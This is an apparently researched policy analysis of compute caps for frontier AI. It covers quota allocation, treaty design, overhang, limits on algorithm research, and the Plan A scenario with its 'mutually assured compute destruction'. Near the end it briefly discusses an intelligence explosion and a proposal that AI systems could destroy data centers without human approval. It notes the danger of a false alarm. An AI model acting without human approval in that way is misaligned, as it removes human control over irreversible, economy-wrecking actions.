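| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Society and safety research are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Interested parties could manipulate most of these conditions. Developers could spend a fixed period preparing for the day it ends, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately. Readiness is the best condition in principle but hard to establish. Finke describes a case in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none broke its safeguards in all ten test cases. When the challenge was open to the public, several people did so within five days.

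Finke would therefore leave the choice to the new organisation that his five-year agreement sets up. The organisation's conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw at four months' notice. Finke chose that period because members might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up, and four months is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. MIRI's draft has no end date, requires 12 months' notice, and obliges a country that leaves to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

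The main risk in Finke's plan is that governments can't agree and the limit disappears. If the cap had fallen by two thirds a year for five years, returning it to its original level would immediately allow 243 times as much effective compute. Calero warns that progress after a pause can be faster than it would have been without one, because better chips and algorithms accumulate during the pause. If that burst comes just as AI is becoming dangerous, the pause may leave less time to prepare than there would have been without it.

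Finke expects the limit to rise in steps, which would spread out the burst. If the regulator let effective compute grow tenfold a year while efficiency continued to triple, the cap would rise about 3.3-fold a year and take four and a half years to return to its original level. The regulator could keep the capability trigger in place during that time and stop the increases if a model did unexpectedly well.

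## Who should give up quota when the cap falls?

Within a country, the most workable method is probably to cut every developer's quota by the same percentage, fix shares several years ahead, and auction some quota to newcomers. The choice is harder between rival countries, because they are unlikely to sell each other quota and each would be left with its first allocation. The method also affects how far the cap has to fall.

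### One ceiling, several possible caps

Companies A, B and C again hold 50, 30 and 20 units. A has doubled its efficiency and the others have made no progress, so effective compute has risen to 150 units. The regulator wants to bring it back to 100.

With equal percentage cuts, the cap has to fall to 66.7 units, as in the earlier calculation. If the regulator cuts only Company A's quota, B and C keep their combined 50 units and A can supply the other 50 effective units with 25 physical ones, so the cap is 75. But if trading moves all the quota to A, it can reach the ceiling alone with 50 physical units, so the cap has to fall to 50.

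Let s be the share of all quota that A ends up using. Average efficiency is then 1 + s, and

cap = 100 ÷ (1 + s)

| How the cut falls | A uses | B uses | C uses | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A loses quota | 25 | 30 | 20 | 75 |
| A's percentage cut is twice the others' | 30 | 24 | 16 | 70 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 33.3 | 20 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| Free trade, if benefits follow the square root of effective compute | 40 | 12 | 8 | 60 |
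| Trade moves all quota to A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The cut in effective compute therefore depends on who finally uses the quota. Suppose the regulator takes 25 units from A, sets the cap at 75 and allows free trade. If A buys all of B's and C's quota, effective compute returns to 150.

A regulator would not need to predict trades if it counted quota in effective compute. Company A would hand in two units of quota for every unit of computation it ran, and the other companies would hand in one. Total effective compute would then stay within 100 no matter who bought quota. But the regulator would need to know each developer's efficiency, and developers would have good reason to understate it.

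These differences last only as long as A's lead. Once B and C have copied its methods, the cap has to be 50 under every method of sharing.

### What each method does to the three companies

Equal percentage cuts are a form of grandfathering. Bornstein and Bedi give the usual formula, in which a company's quota is its past use multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which is two thirds in the example. The regulator has only one number to negotiate, but B and C may find the result unfair. B's effective compute falls from 30 to 20 and C's from 20 to 13.3 because of a discovery they didn't make, while A's rises from 50 to 66.7. A can reply that it paid for the research and that the others will soon copy the discovery.

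Cutting only A's quota leaves everyone's effective compute where it was before the discovery, at 50, 30 and 20. This looks fairer to B and C, but A gets little for its work. At the earlier prices of $4 million to run a unit and $6 million for its quota, a method that saves 25 units is worth $250 million a year to a developer that keeps its quota. If the regulator takes away the quota for those 25 units, A saves only the $100 million in running costs.

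The regulator could instead weight the cuts by risk, as Christoph's multiplier would. If it judged A twice as risky as the others and doubled A's percentage cut, A would lose 40 percent and the others 20 percent. Developers would have a reason to improve their safeguards, but they would dispute their ratings. Someone would also have to decide whether a developer with good safeguards and very capable models is riskier than a careless one with weak models.

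Benchmarking gives out quota at a standard rate per unit of output. Carbon market regulators can measure output in tons of steel, but training has no such unit. If the regulator counted effective compute as output, A's lead in output would give it more quota, which would widen the lead. Equal cuts in the first year would leave A with half the quota and two thirds of the output. A would then get two thirds of the quota in the second year and produce 80 percent of the output, which would give it 80 percent of the quota in the third.

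In an auction nobody has a prior claim, so a startup can bid on the same terms as a company with ten years of use. The startup still needs money to bid, though, and a large company can borrow far more cheaply. Existing developers would oppose auctions because they would have to pay for quota they could otherwise expect to get for free. Bornstein and Bedi fear that the cost would drive companies to countries without a cap, a problem they call "AI leakage".

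In a buyback, the regulator pays developers to give up quota. Those that value it least sell first, so the remaining quota ends up with much the same companies as after an auction, but taxpayers pay instead of developers. This would make agreement easier at first. But if efficiency triples every year and the ceiling stays constant, the regulator has to buy two thirds of the remaining quota every year. It buys fewer units each year, but each does three times as much work and costs roughly three times as much, so the yearly bill hardly shrinks.

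### The ratchet effect

If saving compute leads to a smaller quota, developers will save less of it or hide what they save. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed the general problem that when planners use current performance to set future targets, an enterprise has to weigh the reward for doing well now against a tougher target later. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes the classic example of a Soviet factory manager, who had less reason to try because planners raised the target for later years if the factory met or exceeded its plan.

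Grandfathering has the same flaw if the regulator keeps updating its record of past use. If γ is two thirds, each unit a developer saves this year reduces its quota next year by two thirds of a unit, worth $4 million at a price of $6 million per unit. The reward for saving the unit then drops from $10 million to $6 million, and a developer might run experiments of little value just to keep its recorded use high. If H comes from a fixed past year, the developer keeps the whole $10 million.

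Delay can pay even better than waste. Suppose the regulator will measure efficiency in a year's time and then fix quotas for five years. If A introduces its new method now, it gains $250 million this year. It then loses 25 units of quota and gains $100 million in each of the next five years, or $750 million in all. If it waits until just after the measurement, it gains nothing this year but $250 million in each of the following five, or $1.25 billion. (This leaves out interest and the chance that a rival finds the method first.)

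The strength of the ratchet effect for AI companies is uncertain. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) warns that earlier statistical tests could find a ratchet effect where none existed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which substantial ratchet effects nearly disappeared when the labour market was made competitive. Workers in such a market can leave an employer who punishes high output, but an AI developer under a worldwide cap has no other regulator to go to. Under a national cap, moving abroad would defeat the cap's purpose.

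One remedy is to base the cut on the efficiency of the whole sector. This works well for small developers. If a company with 5 of the 100 units doubles its efficiency, it loses 2.5 units under a cut aimed at it alone, but only about a quarter of a unit under a shared cut. If Company A, which has half the quota, doubles its efficiency, it still loses 16.7 units under a shared cut instead of 25. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so most of the compute would belong to companies that this remedy helps little.

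The regulator could go further and base each company's cut only on its rivals' progress, so that A would lose no quota because of its own discovery. A would keep all 50 units, while B would drop to 17.5 and C to 12.3. Only B and C, which had made no progress, would lose quota, and effective compute would still miss the target, at about 130.

Fixing quota shares for several years gives developers more reason to save compute. If A is entitled to half of whatever the cap is for the next five years, nothing it does changes that share. If the cap also follows a preset schedule, A's discovery doesn't lower the cap either, so A has the full incentive to save compute. That incentive weakens as the five years run out, unless the regulator has already announced the next period's shares or will auction the quota.

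Fixed shares also require a promise that a safety regulator may be unable to keep. If tests reveal a breakthrough that makes A's models dangerous, the regulator should make an emergency cut regardless of what it promised. It can protect most of the incentive by cutting everyone's quota by the same percentage, which leaves the shares unchanged.

### When trading undoes the regulator's choice

In a competitive market, the first allocation determines who pays but not who uses the quota. Montgomery proved this for pollution permits in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972). A company that uses a free unit gives up the price it could have sold it for, as in Bornstein and Bedi's model. Permits therefore flow to their highest-valued use, as Tietenberg (2003) puts it, no matter who received them first.

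Suppose the cap is 75 and each company's benefit rises with the logarithm of its effective compute. The regulator could cut only A's quota, leaving A, B and C with 25, 30 and 20 units, or cut every quota by a quarter, leaving them with 37.5, 22.5 and 15. If the regulator cuts only A's quota, A buys 7.5 units from B and 5 from C, and all three companies end up with the same compute as under the equal cut. At $6 million a unit, A pays its rivals $75 million, but its compute falls no further than it would have under the equal cut. Total effective compute is 112.5 in both cases, so the cap has to fall to 66.7 either way.

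If no trader is large enough to move the price, as the theorem assumes, the regulator can give quota to whoever has the best claim and leave its use to the market. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) shows that when one firm can move the price, it buys too little quota if it is a buyer, to keep the price down, and sells too little if it is a seller, to keep the price up.

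If A has this power in the example and the others accept the market price, the outcome depends on what A receives at the start:

| A's first allocation, out of 75 | A's final use | Effective total |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33.9 | 108.9 |
| 37.5 | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| 60 | 48.1 | 123.1 |

When A starts with exactly the quota it would use in a competitive market, it has no reason to trade and so can't gain from moving the price. A regulator that expects one dominant developer should therefore try to give it about that amount. The calculation assumes that A cares only about its own models and the price of quota. If A also wanted to hold its rivals back, it would keep more quota, and the regulator would need a holding limit to stop it.

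The theorem also fails when a company's future quota depends on what it does now. Under benchmarking or an updated baseline, a company that uses a unit today earns more quota later, so it will use units that aren't worth their price. The theorem doesn't apply either if the parties refuse to trade. A government that thinks its security depends on being ahead in AI may not sell to its main rival at any price.

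### Why Bornstein and Bedi's formula does not fix the total

Bornstein and Bedi chose benchmarking partly because an equal number of allowances for each company would force a service with hundreds of millions of users to turn customers away. They calculate a company's allocation as

allocation = output × benchmark × assistance factor

For steel, output would be the tons a company makes, and the benchmark would be the carbon dioxide allowed per ton. Regulators usually base the benchmark on the more efficient producers. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

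The AI version covers only the computation used to serve customers. Output is the number of FLOP a company uses, and the benchmark is the power allowed per FLOP. The formula doesn't limit output, so the total allocation isn't fixed. If every company doubles its output and the benchmark falls by a third, the total rises by a third. Allocations to new companies increase it further.

Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as chips improve, which would reduce the number of FLOP, but the formula doesn't guarantee that reduction. Suppose a company used 100 units of compute last year, the benchmark is 1 unit of power per unit of compute, and the company's new chips need only 0.8. It gets 100 × 1 = 100 units of power, enough for 125 units of compute. Next year the regulator lowers the benchmark to 0.8 as well. Because the company's compute is now 125, it again gets 125 × 0.8 = 100 units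 of power and can run the same 125 units of compute. Its compute is still a quarter higher than at the start, even though the benchmark has fallen by a fifth.

The design is closer to what Bornstein and Bedi themselves call a credit program, in which companies earn credits for beating a standard and total emissions can keep rising. Such a design may be acceptable if the aim is to reward efficient chips, but it would not work as a cap on training.

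A simple fix is for the regulator to multiply each company's allocation under the formula by the same factor, so that the allocations add up to the cap. If the three companies' allocations came to 130 units and the cap was 66.7, each company would get about 51 percent of its original allocation. However, a company could still increase its share at its rivals' expense by using more FLOP.

### Choosing a method within one country

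| Method | Fairness | Incentive to save compute | New developers | Ease of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts | B and C lose through A's progress | Strong if past use comes from a fixed year | Must buy from rivals | High |
| Benchmarking | Favors whoever produces most | Depends on what counts as output | Get little until they grow | Low for training |
| Auction | Same terms for all, but wealth helps | Strong | Can bid from the start | Incumbents object |
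| Cuts to the most efficient | Preserves everyone's effective compute | Weak | Little help | A objects, and data are secret |
| Cuts weighted by risk | Burdens the most dangerous | Rewards safeguards more than savings | May gain if rated low-risk | Disputes over ratings |
| Buyback | Developers agree to sell, taxpayers pay | Strong if later quotas ignore past sales | No direct help | High until the bill arrives |

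No method does well on everything, but equal cuts and auctions can be combined. With a cap of 66.7, the regulator could auction 10 percent, or 6.7 units, and give A, B and C the remaining 30, 18 and 12 for free. It could then raise the auctioned share every year on a published timetable. Incumbents would have time to adjust, and newcomers would not depend on rivals for all their quota. Per-run caps and safety conditions are probably a better way to handle risk than the division of quota, since trading can undo a targeted cut.

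### Dividing a cut between countries

A treaty that divides compute by past use must first decide whether rented compute counts toward the country that uses it or the country where the chips stand. In November 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimated that China gets about a fifth of its AI compute through remote access to data centers, many of them in Southeast Asia. Rented clusters make up about a third of the compute that China could use to train the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100 chips. If the treaty assigned compute to the country where the chips stand, China would lose that third of its baseline, and Malaysia would gain much of it. ChinaTalk warns that its numbers are only illustrative, but a dispute over a third of a country's baseline could easily cause a negotiation to fail.

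The baseline year matters just as much. On November 16 the US government issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centers if they give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10 percent of China's rented compute that the rule blocks will delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A 2027 baseline would therefore reward the United States for its own export controls. A baseline year still in the future would be worse, because both sides would run all their chips to raise their recorded use.

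The United States has far more compute than China. ChinaTalk projects that US data center capacity will reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It also cites a forecast, made before the rule, that the foreign capacity leased by China's largest cloud companies would approach 4 gigawatts by 2029. These figures don't give the ratio of the two countries' training compute, so suppose that the United States uses 80 units and China 20, with equally good methods. Suppose also that efficiency then triples, so the cap falls from 100 units to 33.3.

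| Rule | United States | China | US cut | China's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts | 26.7 | 6.7 | 67% | 67% |
| Parity | 16.7 | 16.7 | 79% | 17% |
| Halfway between the two | 21.7 | 11.7 | 73% | 42% |

Equal percentage cuts keep the ratio of American to Chinese compute at four to one, but they lengthen the time by which China trails. Without a cap, effective compute might grow 15-fold a year, and China would reach the present American level in about six months. China would need almost three and a half years if the treaty allowed growth of 1.5-fold a year, and it would never reach that level if the treaty held effective compute constant.

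Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and his later essay proposes coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China is unlikely to see this as neutral. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and keep China out of AI governance. Parity would address that complaint, but it would require the United States to give up most of its advantage in AI, which President Trump describes as a contest to win.

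Naval history suggests unequal ratios can work for a while. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States, Britain and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted the lower figure but came to resent it, and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave. A compute treaty could reduce the risk of a country leaving by making the shares more equal on a fixed timetable.

Convergence is much easier if the treaty lets effective compute grow. Under a constant ceiling, the United States loses 15 units when the split moves from 80 and 20 to 65 and 35. If effective compute grows 1.5-fold a year, the total rises from 100 to about 760 in five years and the American 65 percent is almost 500, so both countries have far more than they started with.

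The two sides could not easily reach a better division by trading. Montgomery, discussing an earlier scheme, points out that a market with one buyer and one seller need not reach a competitive price, and a US–China quota market would have roughly that structure. Parity in physical FLOP would not guarantee equal capability either. ChinaTalk argues that the gap between the two countries' models is narrower than the gap in compute, because followers can distill or steal leaders' models. If Chinese developers needed fewer FLOP for a given result, parity in FLOP would put China ahead.

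Countries that have hardly trained any large models would get almost no quota from a baseline of past use. They can argue, with some justification, that the leaders benefited from a period without limits and now want to end it. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra years to phase out CFCs, but a similar grace period would be dangerous for compute, because a single large data center in an exempt country could host the training run that the treaty exists to prevent, whereas a refrigerator factory there would add only a little to global CFC emissions.

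A reserve for latecomers would be safer. If the treaty set aside 10 percent of a global cap of 10²⁷ FLOP for five countries, each would get 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and they could pool their quota to train one model of 10²⁶ FLOP. Many governments might prefer guaranteed access to finished models, which could be provided without the leaders giving up any quota, but this would not satisfy a country that wants AI it can control.

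### Why rival companies cannot simply share out quota

If A, B and C agreed among themselves to limit compute, they would, like a cartel, fix a total, divide it into shares, punish members that exceeded theirs and pay one another for unused portions. The law firm Holland & Knight puts output restrictions in the same legal class as price fixing. It notes that a limit on the quality or pace of production can count as an output restriction too, and the purpose of the cap is to slow improvement. The agreement could therefore count as one even if the companies argued that training compute is an input and that they remained free to sell as much AI as they liked.

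Courts are more lenient when a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, because they then weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. Joint safety research in which each company sets its own development schedule would have a much better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge than a shared cap. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some research ventures between competitors only partial protection.

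Companies already face this legal risk. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to September 12, when the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to what they call "collective restraint", which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable.

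Public statements of support are weak evidence of a binding agreement, so companies could deny having made one. They would lose that defence if they signed a contract with a cap, shares and penalties, and a subscriber could cite the exact amount of compute each company had promised not to use.

US officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad one that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry about strengthening the largest developers. Grandfathered quota would justify that worry, because it would give incumbents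 a scarce asset that every newcomer needed.

Other officials say companies can already cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who says legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, has invited labs to bring their concerns to the department. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies they could share technical information about cybersecurity threats. That statement did not cover sharing output plans, so it offers little help with a compute cap.

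The narrower bill before Congress, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, wouldn't help either. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. OpenAI says its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind need no waiver, but they don't appear to include an agreement to slow development.

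A law creating a quota system would first have to authorise a public agency to set the cap, the initial allocation and the method of cutting it. Companies would then be obeying a law, as power companies do in a carbon market, and would not need to bargain with one another over the total. If the system were part of a treaty, Congress would also have to empower the agency to apply the national share.

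The law would have to permit competitors to buy and sell quota, ideally through an exchange that matched bids without revealing who made them. Without that anonymity, a company that asked a rival for 20 units would reveal that it was planning a training run. The law would also have to protect companies that follow the rules from private lawsuits, including those under state law, because a reassuring letter from the Justice Department would not stop subscribers from suing.

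This protection should not cover every quota deal. If A paid C to leave C's units unused, or A and B agreed not to bid against each other at auction, they would be using the cap to weaken competition without making anyone safer. Congress could exempt ordinary trades and leave such agreements illegal.

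## What can be done when the cap cannot fall far enough?

A regulator can enforce a cap only on training runs it can find. Each cut extends the cap to smaller runs, and after enough cuts the regulator would have to monitor ordinary computers. Governments that still wanted to hold back AI capabilities would then need another method. They could limit research on better algorithms, perhaps while letting compute grow under permits. Or they could restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly.

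### The practical floor

In the earlier example, a chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ran at 40 percent of that speed, which gives about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. Suppose models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP with base-year methods. A developer would then need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days to train one. Better algorithms reduce that number every year:

| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency triples every year | Chips needed if it grows tenfold every year |
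|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 3 | 1,070 | 29 |
| 5 | 120 | Fewer than 1 |
| 7 | 13 | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

These figures are illustrative and leave out progress in chips, which would make the dates earlier. A gaming card a quarter as fast as one of these chips could do nearly as much in a year as the chip does in 100 days.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that compute governance will likely end at a similar point, when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He gives no date. In the example, this happens after about nine years if efficiency triples annually, or two and a half years if it increases 60-fold annually, the highest rate he cites.

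The high rates deserve some weight because people with ordinary hardware would mostly be copying capabilities that others have already reached. But Gundlach's team found that many algorithmic gains shrink at small scale, and a single card may not have enough memory to train a capable model. The cap will therefore probably reach its floor later than the fastest estimates imply.

Enforcement would become difficult well before one chip was enough. About 120 chips fit in a modest server room, and many universities and medium-sized companies could own that many. Pilz and colleagues' access effect makes this worse, since more people can afford a model of a given quality each year. Some capable models already need fairly little compute. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 ×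 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,200 of the example's chips could perform in 100 days. The draft would require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, which three of those chips could reach in the same time.

Keeping hardware concentrated can delay the point at which the cap cannot fall far enough. Barnett recommends that governments track existing chips, stop chip manufacturing from spreading to more countries, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power in large data centers instead of owning chips. He considers lost trust in chip monitoring reversible, the spread of hardware difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

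Barnett also argues that governments should act early because they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. He works at MIRI, but his case for tracking chips doesn't depend on wanting a halt. A government that only wanted to slow AI down, or to make developers use certain safety methods, would need the same information.

### How overhang rewards leaving

A cap that holds capability down also creates overhang, because algorithms and chips keep improving while developers are not allowed to make full use of them. If the ceiling on effective compute stayed constant for five years while algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a country that then left the agreement and put its original chips back to work could use 243 times as much effective compute as the cap allowed. If its stock of chips had also doubled every year, it could use about 7,800 times as much (243 × 32).

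Stopping only algorithmic progress would reduce this to 32, and stopping only chip production would reduce it to 243. Only stopping both prevents overhang. A training cap alone stops neither, because companies can go on buying chips to serve their customers.

The larger the overhang, the more a country can gain by breaking the agreement. Let G be what it gains if nobody notices, L what it loses if others find out, and p the chance that they do. Breaking the agreement pays on average if

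(1 − p) × G > p × L

so inspectors deter it only if p is larger than G ÷ (G + L). If L is 90 and G is 10, a 10 percent chance of detection is enough. If overhang raises G to 90, the chance has to be 50 percent. Inspections that worked in the first year may therefore be too weak in the fifth, even if they are just as good as before.

Overhang can also make countries leave an agreement out of fear. If each government believes the other could leap ahead within weeks, each has a reason to leave first. Heavier penalties for violations could delay this, but they may not deter a country that expects to gain a decisive lead.

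### Limiting research on algorithms

Besides setting compute thresholds, MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks) or that would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. He notes that fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret program without anyone noticing. He also points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

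The most obvious objection is that such rules would restrict free inquiry. In the online discussion of its Plan A scenario, AI Futures Project said that stopping researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks and check developers' safety claims. It also cited the usual arguments against restricting speech.

The reader who had proposed the restrictions replied that more published research was unlikely to change the minds of people who still dismiss the danger. The reader had earlier pointed out that the United States has long controlled publication on military radar and nuclear weapons. The reader also argued that AI advanced mostly because laboratories gave their discoveries away, citing Google's Transformer paper as the main example, and that limits on publication would therefore slow the field a great deal.

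Nuclear secrecy is an imperfect precedent for restricting AI research, because few people outside weapons programs need to know how to build a warhead, whereas a better training method could also help a hospital or a translation company. MIRI says its proposed restrictions are narrowly targeted, but many of the most useful methods are general. Even safety research overlaps with the research a treaty would ban. AI Futures Project thinks it is probably impossible to learn how to make AI systems reliably safe without also improving algorithms.

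Secrecy could also weaken the agreement. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each would have to trust the other not to use it. The reader who wanted restrictions accepted that this would be very bad news but thought any delay was worth having.

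Enforcement may be the harder problem. One critic imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper on a new training method. The company's regulator approves the paper, and American officials take months to establish that the method makes models more capable and perhaps less honest. By then European and American companies have copied it, and presidents have to negotiate over a technical score that few of them understand. The critic doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

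Because efficiency gains compound, even a twofold slowdown would make a large difference. It would lower the yearly efficiency factor, g, from 3 to about 1.7, so efficiency would rise about 16-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. AI Futures Project's scenario for a complete shutdown, Plan S, is far more optimistic. In it, AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress is at least ten times slower. Efficiency would then rise by at most about 70 percent in five years. However, biologists can recognise an attempt to clone a human, whereas the line between ordinary software research and forbidden AI research would be much less clear.

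Restrictions on people would also lose most of their effect once AI systems could do the research themselves, as Barnett warns. Governments that want to limit research would have to start before that happens.

### Plan A: public research and more compute

In *AI 2040*, the scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026 to present its preferred Plan A, the United States and China lead an agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A group of participating countries, the Consortium, holds back software progress, and most improvement comes from more compute. Plan A relies on compute because governments can count chips, limit them and destroy them if the agreement fails, but nobody can take back a published algorithm.

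Companies may still study new algorithms, but they have to publish them, and the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the data centers that train the most advanced models disclose their architectures, training methods and safety techniques, while those that serve customers stay private. AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that publication makes algorithm research less profitable, because competitors can use the results.

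Critics reply that a company could still profit from being first, and that people could use published methods to improve models already available for download. Romeo Dean, who worked on the scenario, conceded in a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

Plan A's permits let production of compute and robots grow fourfold a year, and the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, plus chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s. A permit for one robot costs around $200,000. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend. Many people would depend on this dividend, since Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario. They describe the growth limit as one doubling a year, though the scenario's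 figure is fourfold.

Public research would solve one problem with trading quota, which is that a sale changes total effective compute when one developer has better methods than another. If everyone has access to the same algorithms, it matters much less who buys a permit. The regulator could also measure efficiency without persuading companies to reveal their secrets. If algorithms stopped improving and compute grew fourfold a year, effective compute would also grow fourfold a year, compared with about 15-fold without an agreement.

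Regulating AI chips would require very broad monitoring. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the main duties. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. The post compares this to existing regulation of ordinary products.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman worries less about intrusion than about whether the system can work in time. Plan A needs declarations and new equipment for about 99 percent of the world's AI compute within roughly three years. According to Plan A's own assessment of verification, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet.

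Some chips would probably escape any such count, but AI Futures Project expects them to matter little. In its example, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The project would have half a percent as much research compute as everyone else. A secret project can use a leaked algorithm but can't easily acquire another 100 million chips, which is a good reason to prefer growth in compute to improvements in algorithms.

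### The "dry tinder" objection

In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the research group Forethought accepts much of this reasoning but thinks Plan A could make a collapse of the agreement far more dangerous. It compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with flammable buildings. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

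According to a supplement to the scenario that Forethought quotes, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and then between 1.3-fold and 2-fold a year until 2040. (The fourfold limit applies to production, so the stock can grow at a different rate.) Forethought works this out as a 100-fold increase by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It also uses AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If K is the factor by which compute has grown, the speedup is

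5^(log₁₀ K), or roughly K^0.7

| When the agreement collapses | Growth in compute | Speedup | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25-fold | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | About 600-fold | Less than a day |

A country that broke the agreement could also start using all the banned algorithms at once. By then many more companies and countries would have enough compute to try.

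The speedups are probably too high. A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time no matter how much compute is available. More chips don't shorten a week-long wait for a result, for example. If a tenth of the year's work consists of such waiting, the explosion would take at least five weeks, even in 2040.

Greenblatt's formula, which gives compute an exponent of 0.45, also implies smaller speedups. With no extra labour, 100 times the compute would speed research up about 8-fold, and 10,000 times would speed it up about 63-fold. The true figures would be higher, because AIs that do research run on compute, so more chips would mean more labour. Even an explosion lasting five weeks would leave governments very little time to respond.

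How much this matters depends on the danger without Plan A. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster would change little. If limited compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, the extra chips could make things much worse. But ten years of safety research might make even a fast explosion less dangerous than a slow one in 2030.

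### Would governments destroy the chips?

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes AI Futures Project's answer to the overhang, "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other side to keep running. If either country broke the agreement, its rival could shut down and destroy the compute built since the agreement began. Both would keep some older chips in storage, so the destruction would return them to roughly the amount of compute they had before the agreement.

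This removes most of the overhang if it works, but Forethought doubts that it would. The other side would have to notice a violation and respond quickly, because even a few days' delay could be too long. It would also have to be willing to act, which Forethought considers the biggest problem. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed American data centers, China could expect to lose its own in return. Factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, or a country could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, that could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

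Carrying out the threat would also put China further behind. In the scenario, China has 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35 percent, but China has only 8 percent of the compute in storage and the United States has 80 percent. After the destruction, China's compute would fall from more than half of the American amount to a tenth of it. A Chinese leader might reasonably prefer to keep the data centers and join the race.

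Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centers without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies. Letting compute grow more slowly would be less drastic. If compute doubled every year, it would increase about 1,000-fold in ten years instead of 10,000-fold, and less of the economy would depend on chips that a rival might have to destroy.

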